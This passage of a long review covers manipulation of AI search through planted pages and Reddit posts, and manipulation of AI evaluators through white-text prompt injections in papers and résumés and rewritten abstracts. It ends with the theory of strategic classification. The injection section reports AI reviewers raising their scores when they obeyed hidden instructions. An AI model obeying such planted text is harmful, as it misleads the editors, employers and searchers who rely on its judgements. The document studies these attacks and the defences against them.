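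Posting takes little skill or money. The researchers paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an imaginary imaging technique, and the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of the provider's posts within an hour. But they made only one such purchase, and 古廿 describes a removals company that spent several thousand yuan and published articles for almost a month on a provider's instructions without appearing in any results.

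A planted page that works on one tool may also have no effect on another. The overlap that Liu and colleagues report implies that any two tools shared only about six or seven of their 20 most-cited sites. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that four AI search tools cited very few of the same pages when answering the same question.

### Questions with only one answer online

AI search is easiest to manipulate in a data void, a subject on which the web has little or no reliable material. Guerra and colleagues created or found 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always with a citation. The figure rose to 42% when the researchers excluded pages on new websites that they had not submitted to search engines.

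The tools warned the user about only 26.8% of the planted material they used or cited. Asking in a sceptical tone reduced the success rate slightly, but the sample was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

These results apply to users who already know the planted term. The researchers give the example of a parent who has read about a supplement called "Ulvexa" in a forum and asks whether it is safe for children. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would bring up many other pages. A seller who plants a page in a data void therefore has to get people to ask about the product by name. Once they do, the seller's page may be the only one the tool finds.

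### Companies on Reddit

Reddit, a collection of user-run forums, suits this purpose well. Anyone can join with an email address, and in the Fudan study both Google's AI search and Grok cited it more than any other site. But many forums require users to have a record of posts that others have voted for, and moderators delete a good deal.

In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products had been posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The moderators also blamed the forum's decline on a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

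The moderators could see the posts but had to infer the motive, and they could not measure whether any chatbot's answers had changed. Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, later reported on research suggesting that even a short post could influence AI output. The researchers said 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could make AI agents produce spam or scam content fairly consistently.

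Otterly, a company that sells GEO tools, created four Reddit forums, published 240 posts on 60 topics, and used bots to add comments and votes. After 60 days, its forums ranked sixth for AI citations in a comparison with 126 established ones, according to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026). Otterly has a commercial interest in showing that AI visibility can be bought or built, but it also reported that Reddit closed all four forums for content manipulation.

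Ranking systems use votes as a sign of quality. An audit of Reddit's AI search found that it favoured formal, highly upvoted comments and selected fewer comments that described personal experience (Southern, 2026, *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*). This gives a company that buys votes and writes formally an advantage over an ordinary customer describing what happened when they used the product.

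### How long the effect lasts

Deleting a planted page does not immediately remove it from AI answers. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after eleven days and kept asking the AI tools questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on the last day. The researchers suspect the tools were using stored copies or had not refreshed their search indexes.

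Citations of Otterly's forums lasted longer. Reddit closed the forums around 22 June 2026, and Tousseyn reports that citations then declined gradually until 8 August and stopped after that. Also on 8 August, Reddit's share of all ChatGPT citations in the United States began to fall steeply, from 4.01% to 0.44%. Tousseyn links this drop to a ChatGPT update.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to reduce manipulation, but the change would have immediately made covert marketing on Reddit less valuable. It also took away most of honest Reddit users' influence on ChatGPT's answers, much as Amazon's response to the phones in trees may have taken work from honest drivers.

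In *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, Manic (2026) predicts that the tactic will not work for long. Manic draws a comparison with Google's 2012 Penguin update, which demoted websites that had used bought or artificial links to climb the rankings. ChatGPT now uses Reddit less, which supports the prediction for that site, but companies can move to whichever site the tools rely on next.

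Publicity can also lead chatbots to correct false claims. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and others thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, according to Smithsonian magazine. Chatbots still described the disease as real, and some scientists cited the papers. NDTV reported that the chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström publicised the experiment. A company that plants a claim for profit has good reason not to publicise what it did.

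### What platforms and search companies can do

So far, much of the visible enforcement has come from the sites where people post. Reddit said in July 2026 that new AI tools had cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and were removing nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These figures don't measure how much manipulation Reddit misses. In China, nearly 40 media organisations, industry bodies, universities and technology companies launched a self-regulatory initiative for responsible GEO in April 2026 that opposes planting false or low-quality content, 古廿 reports.

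Search companies are in a harder position, because they choose what to cite but don't control who can post it. Liu and colleagues suggest that these companies cite a wider range of sites, give less weight to very recent posts by ordinary users, and look for groups of similar articles that appear at the same time. The researchers haven't tested these measures, and each would have drawbacks. For example, citing more sites may add worse sources when a specialised subject has only one good one, and giving less weight to recent posts may hide useful news.

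Another approach has the language model judge each source before using it. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), the model uses a library of lessons about source reliability to sort search results into those it can use as evidence, suspicious ones it may use only as a fallback, and those it must not cite.

*GEO-Flag* (2026) instead tries to detect whether someone has optimised a page for AI search, and tests its detector on 281 pairs of optimised and ordinary pages. Such a detector could help a search company decide which pages to examine, but it would be a poor basis for excluding them. The rain-jacket company that tidied up an accurate page has also optimised it, and a false review written in a customer's ordinary language may show no sign of optimisation.

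## Résumés, essays and papers written to please an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is a model that scores people or their work from text they submit. It may read only what the job applicant, pupil or researcher wrote, whereas a seller who plants a claim online usually competes with pages that other people wrote. A candidate can therefore raise the score by changing the style, stressing different facts or hiding an instruction in the document, without being better at the job or having run a sounder experiment.

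### Keywords for an automated marker

Other students used the same trick as the Los Angeles pupil who got full marks on Edgenuity with two sentences and a list of keywords. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes one who used it for a whole semester and got full credit "pretty much every time". Another used it only for questions they had no idea how to answer, and it worked more often than not.

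Edgenuity was marking short answers, but software that grades longer essays has a similar weakness. One such program, e-rater, has rewarded nonsensical essays for their complex vocabulary. A teacher who glanced at such an essay, or at a list of keywords, would see the problem at once.

### Hidden instructions in papers and résumés

Language models do not reliably distinguish a document from instructions written inside it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, July 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv that contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Ten only demanded a positive review. Three outlined the review, including trivial weaknesses for the model to mention.

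Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites, but authors could have removed the text before posting, so 18 is a minimum. In one experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, injected text had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked the model for criticism.

Some authors said the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would have caught those reviewers too. The instructions in all 18 papers asked for praise or acceptance.

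Major machine-learning conferences now forbid the practice. ICML rejects such papers without review, and Gal notes that its penalties can extend to an author's other submissions. Lin suggests that journals compare the text in a file with the text visible in an image of the page, which would expose white lettering. Asking a model to look for hidden instructions is less dependable. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which this method caught many fixed instructions but worked much less well once attackers adapted to it.

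ICML also hid text of its own in papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The text instructed any language model reading the paper to include particular phrases in its review. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken this agreement as reviewers, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026).

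Job applicants hid white text in résumés before researchers tried it in papers. Lin gives no figures on how often this worked or how employers responded. Employers could also check for hidden text by comparing a résumé's file with its visible page.

### Rewriting only the abstract

Gal's June 2026 study tested whether authors could raise AI review scores without hiding anything. It used 100 papers: 40 human-written papers rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR, 40 AI-generated papers rejected by the Agents4Science conference, and 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. A language model rewrote only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper.

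The model usually wrote four versions of the abstract at a time. An AI reviewer scored the paper with each version, and if the best one scored higher than the current abstract, it became the starting point for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers compared eight AI reviews of the paper containing the original abstract against eight of the paper containing the new one. They counted the attempt as a success if the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount.

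One study tested three ways to rewrite a paper's abstract for an AI reviewer: rewording it without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. At least one strategy succeeded for about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers. In those cases, ratings on a ten-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The process took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

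Using the best of three strategies makes success by chance more likely. Each significance test would pass by chance up to 5% of the time, so three tests could produce chance successes for up to 15% of papers. The 38% success rate is well above that, but it would be lower for an author who tried only one strategy. The rating gains also exclude papers for which the rewrite failed.

The success rate was over 50% among papers the AI reviewer had first marked for rejection, compared with less than 30% for borderline papers. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean. If eight reviews happened to underrate a paper, the next eight would probably rate it higher regardless of what the abstract said.

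Clearer writing is a weak explanation for the higher ratings. The AI reviewers' scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, although the experiments had not changed. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals by one automatic measure.

An author would not need to know which model a journal used, because abstracts optimised for one model also raised ratings from others, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ratings from these other models rose less often, but by a similar amount when they did.

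The method worked less often on the *Nature Communications* papers. Writing a new abstract from a summary succeeded for four papers (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT. Those papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

### Reframing the whole paper

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let a model revise much more of each paper, including the introduction, related work and discussion. It could reword the methods but not alter their substance, and it could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. The model revised each paper over as many as eight rounds, using the AI reviewer's comments to decide what to change. Across more than 500 papers and three reviewer models, 75.1% of attempts raised the score by at least one point out of ten, and the average gain was 1.21.

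The most effective edits changed how the reviewer interpreted the evidence. Rounds that repositioned a paper against earlier work produced a new best version 49% of the time, compared with 28% for rounds that polished the prose. In one case, an AI reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", and the next review listed this as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, a weak acceptance.

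When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, its score tended to level off between 5 and 5.5, just below the usual threshold for acceptance.

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 papers with their AI reviews and asked it to revise each paper once, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Even this single revision raised the papers' AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

### AI-written résumés

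Hiring models can favour AI-written text even when the applicant is not trying to influence them. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had several language models produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. After controlling for content quality, the researchers found a bias of 67% to 82% towards the model's own version across the major models.

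They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The simulations used models from 2024 and do not show how many real applicants lost interviews.

The applicant's choice of AI tool had a less consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over those written by Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o did not consistently favour its own text over that of other models. Applicants may therefore benefit from using any popular chatbot, even if they do not know which software an employer uses.

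### When good writing looks like gaming

An applicant who asks a chatbot to tidy a clumsy résumé may get this advantage without knowing it exists. The tidier résumé may also help an employer see the applicant's real skills. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic writing assistance improved résumés and increased hiring.

The same difficulty arises with papers. Gal's most successful strategy was to write a new abstract from a summary, following instructions to be clear and precise and to avoid hype and unsupported claims. A supervisor might give a doctoral student the same advice. If the old abstract obscured a good result, the new one helps every reader and deserves a higher presentation score. But the experiment is no sounder than before, so the same edit counts as gaming if it also raises the soundness score.

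Baumann and colleagues argue that automatic rewriting does not simply improve papers. Nobody checked the automatic revisions, and some added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers also became more alike, so a field that rewarded such rewriting could lose some variety in how researchers present their work.

In *Review Arcade* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised papers in response to AI reviews and significantly raised the scores of up to 35% of the papers. They conclude that whether this counts as gaming depends on how far one trusts human reviewers to look beyond surface improvements. They were surprised that letting the model fabricate evidence did not raise scores much, possibly because the fabrications contradicted other parts of the paper.

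A detector cannot distinguish an honest edit from a self-serving one, because the two may be word for word the same, as with web pages optimised for AI search. Detectors of AI writing are also unreliable at detecting it. When organisers of the NeurIPS conference checked 969 position papers in 2026, a detector gave 28.2% of them the maximum AI score, but an analysis in 100-word sections put only 12.7% in the high-confidence group. Even a perfect detector would show only who had used AI, which many conferences allow.

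### Whether inflated reviews sway editors

Gal writes that inflated AI reviews could lead some editors to accept papers they would otherwise reject, but reports no experiment with human editors. The closest evidence comes from real conferences.

Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of AI peer review that papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. This is consistent with lenient AI reviews influencing decisions. But the researchers had to infer which reviewers used AI, and the papers' authors had not necessarily tried to influence the AI.

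*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that compared a ban on AI with a policy that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own writing. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were nearly identical. However, the permissive policy did not allow reviewers to ask AI for a judgement, and 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey that they had used AI. The trial also did not test how inflated AI reviews affect editors, so that effect remains unknown.

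### Tested remedies

Using several evaluators helps if they have different biases. Xu and colleagues combined the main hiring model with smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing, and took the majority vote. They also tried telling the model to ignore who or what had written a résumé. These measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by between 17% and 63%.

In peer review, adding more AI reviewers may help less, because the same rewrite can raise a paper's scores from several models. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Another option is to paraphrase every submission before the AI reviewer reads it. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that this removed part of the advantage of an optimised abstract. Paraphrasing would probably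 help less when a paper presents a weakness as a strength, since a faithful paraphrase would keep that framing.

Checking claims against evidence deals with the problem more directly, but a model that reads only the paper may do it badly. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), whose experiment Wang and colleagues describe, edited 133 accepted papers so that the evidence no longer supported important claims. The AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after harmless edits. Luo and colleagues (2025) found that auditors' accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when they received a project's code, logs and run records as well as the paper. This evidence is also harder to fake than an abstract, at least for an author who has not done the work.

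Some evidence also supports leaving decisions to people. Baumann and colleagues found that average scores from human-written reviews predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026 better than those from AI-generated reviews did. Human scores reached 0.82 and AI scores 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. These figures measure agreement with the final decisions, which may themselves have been wrong.

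The AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 papers in its full review stage an AI review with no score or recommendation, so authors had no AI score to inflate. Reviewers surveyed for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) said the AI raised points that people would have struggled to find but missed others that people would probably have caught. Human judgement also takes the most people's time of these remedies. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the shortage of reviewers is a large part of why conferences turned to AI.

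## How people respond to a known decision rule

Authors who polish a paper for an AI reviewer have to find out by trial and error what it rewards. Research on strategic classification starts from a simpler case, in which an institution announces its rule and people respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Its opening example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home. Studies have found that this number predicts success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many and leave them unread.

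In the model, the institution publishes a rule f that gives every set of features x an outcome, 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Their best response is the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The institution knows how hard it is for people to change their features, so it can work out how they would respond to each rule it could publish. It chooses the rule that classifies the most people correctly by their original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other moves.

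### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600, and people whose true score is 600 or more are the ones who will repay. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each point of score costs 0.02 to fake. Nobody will pay more than 1 for a loan worth 1, so nobody fakes more than 50 points. Applicants from 550 to 599 raise their scores to 600 and get loans they will not repay. (An applicant at exactly 550 breaks even, and the example assumes that they go ahead.)

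A bank that expects this can raise the cut-off to 650. An applicant at 599 would then need 51 more points, which would cost 1.02, so they would give up. Everyone with a true score of 600 or more can still reach 650 for 1 or less. The bank therefore lends to all the qualified applicants and nobody else, as it would if faking were impossible.

With the cut-off at 650, qualified applicants who score between 600 and 649 have to fake to pass. The cost is 0.20 for an applicant at 640 and 1, the whole value of the loan, for one at 600. Raising the cut-off from 600 to 650 means that the people faking are all qualified, where before they were all unqualified.

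The bank's calculation is easy here because there is only one feature and every point costs the same. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a wider class of costs, called separable, which roughly depend on the difference in price between where a person starts and where they end up. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. They also prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method exists.

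They also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost function was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

### What accuracy costs the people being judged

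Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, argue that this way of choosing a rule counts only the institution's interests. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. If qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly between 600 and 700, the loan example gives these figures:

| Cut-off | Unqualified applicants accepted | Social burden |
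|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 to 599 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 to 599 | 0.06 |
| 650 | None | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable under their assumptions. Once people respond, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cut-off also imposes a larger social burden. The most accurate cut-off, 650 in this example, is the most burdensome one worth considering, because raising it further would increase the burden and make the bank less accurate.

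The table also suggests why a bank might stop halfway. Raising the cut-off from 600 to 625 removes half of the range of wrongful approvals and imposes a quarter of the full burden. The next 25 points add three times as much burden, because each increase affects everyone who was already burdened as well as some people who were not. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a cut-off between the extremes according to the setting. An aid organisation deciding whom to help after a disaster should be reluctant to make people in need prove it at great expense, but it also risks losing limited supplies to people who exaggerate.

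Another reason they give for moving slowly is that people need time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An institution could start with the ordinary cut-off and raise it as such knowledge spreads.

### Applicants who pay more per point

So far every applicant has faced the same cost of faking. Now suppose the cost is 0.04 a point for half of them, group B, and still 0.02 for the rest, group A. Members of group B will fake at most 25 points. With the cut-off at 650, the bank still judges group A perfectly, but it rejects qualified members of group B whose true scores are between 600 and 624. The bank would judge group B perfectly with a cut-off of 625, but it would then accept unqualified members of group A whose true scores are between 575 and 599.

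A separate cut-off for each group would solve the bank's problem, but institutions can rarely apply different standards to legally protected groups. With a single cut-off, the bank has to choose between 625 and 650. At 640, for example, it wrongly accepts members of group A from 590 to 599 and wrongly rejects members of group B from 600 to 614.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds whatever weight an institution puts on each kind of error. Its best rule makes mistakes in favour of the group with lower costs and against the group with higher costs. In the loan example, the two ranges of error always add up to 25 points, so if scores are spread evenly and the two errors are equally bad for the bank, it has no reason to prefer one cut-off to another, although applicants have strong reasons. If a default costs the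 bank more than a lost customer, it will choose 650, which puts all the errors on group B.

Meeting a decision rule can be harder for some people even when everyone faces the same prices. A test-preparation course may cost every family the same, but a poorer family gives up more to pay for it. Milli and colleagues add cases where people differ in time or information. When universities let academics of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth, the gap between men's and women's tenure rates widened. The suggested explanation is that men did more research during the year because women still did more of the childcare.

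A group can also carry a larger burden when raising a score costs its members the same as everyone else. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. More of these Black borrowers therefore started below any given cut-off, and raising the cut-off widened the gap between the groups' burdens. The researchers used real scores and repayment data but assumed the cost of raising a score by a point, which a lender would have to estimate from how applicants behave.

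Hu and colleagues found that a subsidy meant to help group B pay for its points can leave both groups worse off. Suppose group B makes up most of the applicants, so the bank makes the fewest errors by setting the cut-off at 625. The bank then offers a subsidy that cuts group B's cost from 0.04 to 0.025 a point. Members of group B can now afford 40 points, so the bank's best cut-off rises to 640. A member of group B who scores 620 used to pay 0.20 for five points and now pays 0.50 for twenty. One who scores 630 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. Group A faces the higher cut-off without any subsidy. The bank makes fewer wrongful approvals, and if that saves it more than it spends on the subsidy, only the bank gains.

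The subsidy fails because it makes faking cheaper, and the bank responds by raising its cut-off. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that reduce the cost of real improvement but not the cost of manipulation. In that model, larger subsidies always lower the total cost to applicants, and large enough ones also narrow the gap between groups in how many people improve. To help group B, a bank would do better to subsidize something that makes people more able to repay.

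### When effort changes the true quality

The loan example assumes that nothing an applicant does affects whether they will repay. That assumption fits unread books and fake scores, but a rule can also lead people to study or pay off debts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an institution can choose a rule under which people do best by actually improving.

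In one example, a teacher sees a pupil's test and homework marks but not how the pupil earned them. The pupil has a fixed amount of effort to spend. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 marks to the homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each.

If only the test counts, the pupil cheats, because an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of studying adds 2. If the test and the homework each count for half of the grade, an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5 points to the grade. An hour of studying adds 2, because it raises both scores, so the pupil studies. The pupil also studies if the test has any other weight between one third and two thirds. The teacher does not have to catch anyone or make cheating harder.

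If an hour of studying added only 1 mark each to the test and the homework, no weighting of the two would encourage pupils to study. A pupil could get the same marks by cheating on the test for 20 minutes and copying homework for 20 minutes, with 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule will encourage the desired effort unless people can replace it with a smaller amount of other effort and do at least as well on every feature. They also show that if no simple weighted sum works, no more complicated rule that rewards higher marks will work either.

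A restaurant on a review site can buy good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food improves both its reviews and its visitor numbers. A site that ranks restaurants by a balance of the two therefore gives owners more reason to improve the food than a site that uses only one. That may still not be enough, since fake reviews cost much less than hiring a better cook.

The teacher in this model knows how much each activity adds to each mark, and the pupil always wants a higher grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions, where people work only until they are reasonably sure of passing. It also accounts for people who do not fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another.

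### Features that cause the outcome

To reward improvement, an institution has to know which changes in a feature also change the true quality. Miller and colleagues point to evidence that rewarding workers for punctuality does not make them more productive, although one might expect it to. They prove that any reliable method of designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out which features cause the outcome. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as establishing cause and effect, which generally takes more than past data on who repaid or who performed well.

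*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two ways researchers have tried to get the missing information. An institution can change its rule over time and see how outcomes change, or it can treat the rules it has already published as a kind of natural experiment. Both methods need further assumptions, and researchers have studied them for predicting a number, such as a grade, rather than for making yes-or-no decisions.

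However, a designer cannot simply drop every feature that has no causal effect. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on such a feature can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the feature involves changing a cause of the outcome. For example, an exam mark does not make anyone know more history, but if invigilators make cheating difficult, most pupils will find it easier to raise their marks by studying, and they will learn more history as a result.

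*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows how an institution can gain from basing decisions on causes of the outcome it wants to predict. In the paper's lending example, income affects whether people repay, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on family background. Suppose everyone who earns at least $50,000 repays and nobody who earns less than $40,000 does. In between, repayment depends on family support that the bank cannot see. A bank that requires $50,000 at first turns away some people who would have repaid. But if a loan is valuable enough that everyone in between raises their income to $50,000, all of them will repay and the bank will make no errors.

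A lending rule that rewarded income would make no errors even if loans became more valuable and people tried harder to qualify, since the extra effort would go into raising their income. A rule that rewarded education would be less safe, because an applicant could take a cheap course to meet it without becoming more able to repay.

These perfect results require that uncertainty ends at some level of income and that applicants are willing to reach that level. Where either condition fails, Góis and colleagues find that ignoring education protects the bank from gaming but discards real information about applicants. A rule based only on causes can therefore be less accurate, especially when few people change their behaviour.

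Góis and colleagues also reach a more favourable conclusion about applicants than Milli and colleagues did. A person who games their way to a loan may later default on it, so a rule they could not fool may serve them better in the long run. The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions. In the model Milli and colleagues used, nothing applicants do changes whether they repay, so the qualified applicant who fakes 50 points has wasted the money. Góis and colleagues assume that the same effort can make applicants better able to repay. Which result applies to an actual lender depends on what its applicants change, and Góis and colleagues tested theirs only on synthetic data.

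Most real rules probably produce some faking and some real improvement. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that a loan applicant who raises their score from 600 to 650 becomes as likely to repay as people who scored 650 all along. They prove that when the decision depends on a single score, the most accurate cut-off lies between the one for people who never respond and the one for people who only fake, which in this example means somewhere from 600 to 650. When researchers do not know how much people improve, the stricter of these two cut-offs is the better guide to the most accurate one, according to the paper.

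The assumption is generous because it treats anything people do to raise their score as worth what the score suggests. For example, a family with an attic full of unread books would count as a family of readers. The model is more plausible when people raise their score by taking training courses or reducing their debts than when the score depends on facts they report about themselves.

### People who do not know the rule

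Few banks publish their full scoring formula. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who don't know the rule and estimate it from a sample of other people's features and results.

A little uncertainty is enough to undo the bank's solution. Suppose an applicant knows that the bank accepted someone with 660 and rejected someone with 640. If they want to be safe, they will aim for 660 rather than the real cut-off of 650. A qualified applicant at 620 then pays 0.80 when 0.60 would have been enough. A qualified applicant at 605 would have to pay 1.10, so they don't apply, although they could have reached 650 for 0.90.

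Extra costs of this kind also appear when the hidden part of the rule is meant to help people. A lender may adjust its decisions to meet a fairness requirement, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, hiding such a requirement raises manipulation costs for both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, because people cannot tell what they need to change. But if the lender discloses the requirement, advantaged applicants may use the information to widen the gap it was meant to close.

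People can now also ask a chatbot for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among the features, without revealing the decision rule. On average, simulated people who followed the advice raised their scores and their true qualifications about as much as the standard model predicts for people who know the rule, and in some cases more.

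This suggests that when the important features are easy to guess, keeping a rule secret offers less protection than it used to. The standard model also did better at predicting averages than individuals. The chatbots spread effort more evenly across the features and gave different people more varied advice than the model predicted. But nobody had to carry out the advice, so the experiment does not show what real applicants would do after reading it.

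### People who misjudge the rule or give up

Even people who know the rule may not respond to it in the best way. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this with real participants, which is rare in this field. Participants saw how much each feature counted and decided which to change. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew with more features or more unequal weights. Some participants also put too much effort into whichever feature started out lowest.

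Suppose a bank's score is 80% income and 20% savings, each marked out of 100, and the cut-off is 58. An applicant who thinks the weights are 60% and 40% will make different mistakes depending on where they start. With 40 for income and 80 for savings, they believe they have 56 points and need only two more. In fact they have 48, so a small change leaves them well short. With 65 for income and 30 for savings, they already have 58 but believe they have 51, so they make an improvement they do not need.

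Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a bank can lose as well as benefit when applicants are bad at gaming its decision rule. The bank makes more errors than it would with perfectly rational applicants if many of the people who fall short are qualified and many of those who do more than they need to are unqualified.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If applicants feel every 0.02 they spend as if it were 0.04, they will fake at most 25 points. The bank that raised its cut-off to 650 then rejects qualified people with scores from 600 to 624, as it did with group B. The paper calls this over-defence, because the bank is guarding against faking that does not happen.

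A bank can also make the opposite mistake and defend too little against gaming. People who overrate a small chance of success, or who dread rejection, may spend more than the loan is worth. If some of them are willing to pay 1.40, they can fake 70 points, so the bank's cut-off of 650 lets in unqualified applicants with true scores as low as 580. The paper takes these biases from general research on decision-making rather than from observing loan applicants, so a bank cannot tell from the paper which of the two mistakes it is making.

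A bank that misjudges people's costs makes the same errors. If each point costs 0.025, applicants will add at most 40, and the 650 cut-off rejects qualified people with initial scores from 600 to 609. If each point costs 0.01, the bank accepts unqualified people with initial scores from 550 to 599, as it did originally. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that an institution that does not know what people want cannot calculate its best rule in advance. It has to publish a rule, watch how people respond and adjust it over many rounds.

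### Lenders and borrowers over time

When an institution adjusts its rule repeatedly, people have time to adjust their behavior too. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* models many lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt strategies that have done better than average. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who would repay anyway, can leave their application alone or pay to strengthen it. Bad borrowers can fake improvement at a cost of 1 or actually improve at a cost of 5. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, and the lender earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 50 if not.

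When moderate lenders cannot detect faking and half of the borrowers are good, every starting point tested led to the same result. All lenders became strict, all good borrowers paid to strengthen applications that were already good enough, and all bad borrowers faked. Moderate lenders disappear because bad loans cost them so much. Strict lenders turn down bad borrowers whether they fake or improve, so bad borrowers choose whichever is cheaper. The good borrowers are in the same position as the applicants between 600 and 649 in the loan example, although here no lender set out to calculate the best rule.

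Moderate lenders can survive if more than five sixths of borrowers are good, because profits from good loans then cover losses from bad ones. Even when 85% of borrowers were good, moderate lenders survived from only 15% of starting points.

Better detection changed the result much more. When moderate lenders could spot every fake, 96% of starting points ended with moderate lenders, good borrowers who paid nothing extra, and bad borrowers who improved. The researchers accept that perfect detection is unrealistic, so they also tried recourse, telling rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. They assumed strict lenders gave this advice, accepted people who followed it, and still caught those who faked.

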